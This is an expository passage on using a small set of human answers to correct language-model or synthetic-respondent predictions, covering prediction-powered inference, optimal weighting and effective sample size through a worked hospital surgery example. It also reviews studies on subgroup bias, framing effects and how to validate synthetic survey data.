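Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, describe a method that uses a few human answers to correct many predictions:

corrected estimate = model's average over many cases + average of (human answer − model answer) over a few cases

Suppose the hospital asks 400 patients, chosen at random from the same population as the 10,000 whose records the model has read. Of these, 54% choose surgery, while the model predicted 61% for the same people. The corrected estimate is 0.62 + (0.54 − 0.61) = 0.55.

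Its precision depends on how often the model is wrong about individuals. Say it was wrong about 66 of the 400, predicting surgery for 47 who refused it and missing 19 who chose it. The standard error is then:

√(variance of the differences ÷ 400 + variance of the model's answers ÷ 10,000)

The two variances are 0.160 and 0.236, so the corrected estimate has a standard error of 0.021, compared with 0.025 for the patients' answers alone. Without the model, the hospital would need answers from about 590 patients to get the same standard error as the corrected estimate. Statisticians call this number the effective sample size.

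Rearranging the formula shows what the model contributes:

corrected estimate = human average + (model's average over many cases − model's average over the few)

Here the corrected estimate is 0.54 + (0.62 − 0.61) = 0.55. The model's predictions suggest that the 400 patients happened to be slightly less inclined to surgery than the other 10,000, so the correction adds 1 point. If the model had predicted surgery 10 points more often in both groups, the result would be the same.

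The method works only if both sets of cases come from the same population and the model did not learn from the 400 answers. It also treats people's answers as the truth, so if the doctor quoted only the survival rate to the 400 patients, the corrected estimate will contain their framing effect. The method can therefore improve a prediction or a report of what patients choose, but not an estimate of what they would want on reflection.

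*Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) corrects yes-or-no judgments by estimating how often a model makes each kind of mistake. Its method was designed to test whether a language model's failure rate is below a set limit, but it also works for the hospital. The model predicted surgery for 91% of the patients who chose it and 26% of those who didn't. If the true share is p, the model should predict surgery for 0.91p + 0.26(1 − p) of all patients, which equals 62% when p is about 55.5%. This approach is somewhat less precise than prediction-powered inference, but it shows which mistakes the model makes.

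### How much a model can add

The plain correction can be less precise than the human answers alone, because a poor model adds its own errors. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, solve this by multiplying the model's contribution by a weight, λ:

corrected estimate = human average + λ × (model's average over many cases − model's average over the few)

When λ is 0, the formula does not use the model's answers. The best λ is the covariance between human and model answers, divided by the product of the variance of the model's answers and 1 + n/N, where n is the number of people and N is the number of extra model answers. In the hospital example, the best λ is about 0.66, which lowers the standard error from 0.021 to 0.019.

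With the best weight and an unlimited supply of model answers, the variance of the estimate becomes:

variance of the human average × (1 − ρ²)

Here ρ is the correlation between a person's answer and the model's answer for that person. The table shows what this means for a survey of 400 people.

| Source of predictions | Correlation | Variance removed | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital twins (Peng and colleagues) | 0.20 | 4% | 417 |
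| Gemini 2.5 Flash (Suchecki and Florès) | 0.28 | 8% | 434 |
| Average answer for each profile (Suchecki and Florès) | 0.44 | 19% | 494 |
| The invented hospital model | 0.67 | 45% | about 730 |

The hospital's model therefore predicted individuals far better than the synthetic respondents did. For Gemini's answers, the plain correction with λ = 1 would have raised the variance by about 35%.

Human noise also limits the gain. If half of the variance in people's answers is occasion noise, even a model that perfectly predicted everyone's settled opinion would correlate with their answers at only 0.71, and could at most double the effective sample size. Jessica Hullman (2025), in *Validating language models as study participants*, cites noisy human behaviour as one reason gains have reached only about 15%, even with far more simulated answers than human ones.

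### What applications have found

Broska, Howes and van Loon (2025), in *The Mixed Subjects Design*, propose treating human answers as the gold standard and model answers as extra, possibly informative observations. They combined 10,000 human decisions in moral dilemmas with 100,000 model decisions, which raised the effective sample size to at most 11,275, according to Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026), in *This human study did not involve human subjects*. By the formula above, this implies a correlation of about 0.35. At that correlation, even unlimited model decisions would have raised the effective sample size only to about 11,400.

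The benefit can look larger when researchers compare the corrected estimate with the model's original one. *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (Krsteski, Russo and colleagues, 2025) used four language models to estimate average answers to one question about diet and two about public opinion. Without correction, the estimates were off by 35% to 86% on average, depending on how the researchers prompted or trained the models. With a weighted correction based on data from 100 people, the average error fell to between 3% and 5%.

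Most of that improvement came from the 100 people, whose average would have been unbiased without any model. Adding the model made their answers as informative as those of 101 to 107 people on average. The largest gain was 14%, on the diet question, when the model had a description of each person based on their earlier answers. With λ fixed at 1, the effective sample size fell by 32% to 43% on average. Krsteski and colleagues also found that a researcher with few human answers should use most of them for correction rather than training the model.

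Wei and Zhu tested the method on 83 questions from two large American surveys, using census data on more than 3 million people for the extra predictions. Ordinary statistical models trained on survey answers increased the effective sample size by about 7% to 12% on average, while the best language models added less than 3%. Gains were generally smaller for estimates of how answers differed by sex, age, education or race.

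A language model may be more useful than a statistical model for a new question, because a statistical model must be trained on earlier answers. In Wei and Zhu's study, GPT-5-mini predicted people's self-rated health about as well as a statistical model trained on 1,000 people's answers, but the statistical model did better when trained on 5,000.

In *Large Language Models*, Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2024) reach a similar conclusion for economics, where researchers often use models to classify texts. Without human labels for comparison, a different choice of model or prompt could change the size, sign and statistical significance of a result. They argue that simulated subjects can amplify a small human sample but can't fully replace it.

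Hullman and colleagues ask whether a researcher who has enough human answers to measure the model's bias still needs the model. If answers from 400 patients already settle the hospital's question, adding the model may not be worth the extra work. The case for adding it is stronger when each interview is expensive and the decision depends on a small difference.

### When a correction does not carry over

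A correction measured on a whole population can make estimates for some groups within it worse. Suppose the hospital's model overstates the share choosing surgery by 14 points among men but is right on average about women, and half the patients are men. The overall bias is 7 points. Subtracting 7 points from both groups' estimates leaves the men's 7 points too high and makes the women's 7 points too low.

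*When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* (Tigre and Souto, 2026) cites a result from Krsteski and colleagues in which a population-level correction reduced bias for non-Hispanic white people by 44.7% but increased it for women by 58.5%. The hospital could correct each group separately, but dividing 400 patients among eight equal groups would leave 50 in each, and each group's standard error would be nearly three times that of the full sample.

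Comparisons between groups can also be biased even when a model's labels are highly accurate. Hullman and colleagues cite a simulation by Egami and colleagues in which the labels were 90% accurate. A regression that used them was biased by about 30%, and its 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40% of the time. This can happen when errors are more common in one group than in another, or run in a different direction.

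Tigre and Souto distinguish between simulating the wrong people and giving wrong answers for the right people. If a hospital simulates patients from records that include too many young people, it can give the young patients less weight. But if the model overstates how many young patients choose surgery, reweighting the patients won't remove that error, and the hospital needs answers from real patients to measure it.

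The human answers can also mislead if people's choices affect whether they reply. Patients who fear surgery might ignore the questionnaire, and the correction would then move the estimate toward the wrong number. When Tigre and Souto simulated this kind of non-response, intervals that should have contained the true value 95% of the time did so at most 0.2% of the time.

A model's accuracy on one question is also weak evidence of its accuracy on another. Tigre and Souto cite work by Morris and colleagues where synthetic estimates came within about 4 points of the real result on a frequently polled question, but missed by 10 to 18 points on new questions about immigration. The model may have learned the familiar result from published polls.

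Hullman and colleagues describe a sounder way to generalise. The researcher defines the full set of questions in advance, tests the model on a random sample, and uses the results to estimate its accuracy on the rest. This works even if the model has memorised some of the questions, because a random sample should contain about the same proportion of them as the full set. However, the method only estimates average accuracy across the set and doesn't show the direction of the error on each question.

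A new prompt or model version also needs a new check. Cummins (2025) compared 252 ways of generating synthetic respondents and found that they differed substantially in how well they reproduced the ranking of individuals, the distribution of answers and the correlations between questionnaire scales.

### Four separate checks

A model can match people in one respect and fail in another, so a check should measure at least four things separately:

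| Property | What to compare |
|---|---|
| Mean | The average human and model answers to the same question |
| Spread | The standard deviations, and the share choosing each option |
| Response to framing and anchors | The size and direction of the effect in people and in the model |
| Agreement with individuals | Each person's answer and the model's answer for that person |

A correlation can't reveal a constant error, as with Goldberg's psychologists, so the mean needs a separate check. *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?* (Badawi, Rahimi and colleagues, 2025) found such an error when four language models and three experts rated replies to people seeking mental health support. The models agreed well with the experts about which sources gave better guidance, but systematically gave higher scores than the experts did.

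The spread of the answers also needs a separate check, because D'Ecclesiis and colleagues found that the model that best predicts individuals may not have the most realistic spread.

Checking only the mean can completely miss a framing effect, because a model that ignores the wording can still be right on average. To test for the effect, the hospital should randomly assign patients to hear either the survival rate or the mortality rate. It should also give the model both wordings, repeating each enough times to measure how much the model's answers vary when the wording stays the same. To test for anchoring, it should show people and the model the same anchors.

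This check needs more people than a check of the mean. With 200 patients per wording, the hospital could measure the human framing effect only to within about 10 points. That is enough to detect an effect of 30 points, but not to tell whether a model's effect of 35 points is too large.

Models often exaggerate experimental effects. Hullman and colleagues cite a study by Cui and colleagues that repeated 156 experiments with language models. The models reproduced the direction and significance of up to 81% of the main effects, but also produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that had not been significant in people. A researcher who tested only well-established biases would miss these extra effects.

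A model's agreement with individuals is easier to interpret if the researcher knows how consistently those people answer. Park and colleagues, whose simulations used two-hour interviews, asked the same people the same survey questions again two weeks later. According to Hullman and colleagues, the simulations matched people's survey answers 85% as accurately as people matched their own. For example, if people repeat 80% of their answers, a model that matches 68% of their answers would score 85%. Without the second round of questions, a researcher could not tell how much of the remaining 32% came from the model's errors and how much from people's inconsistency.
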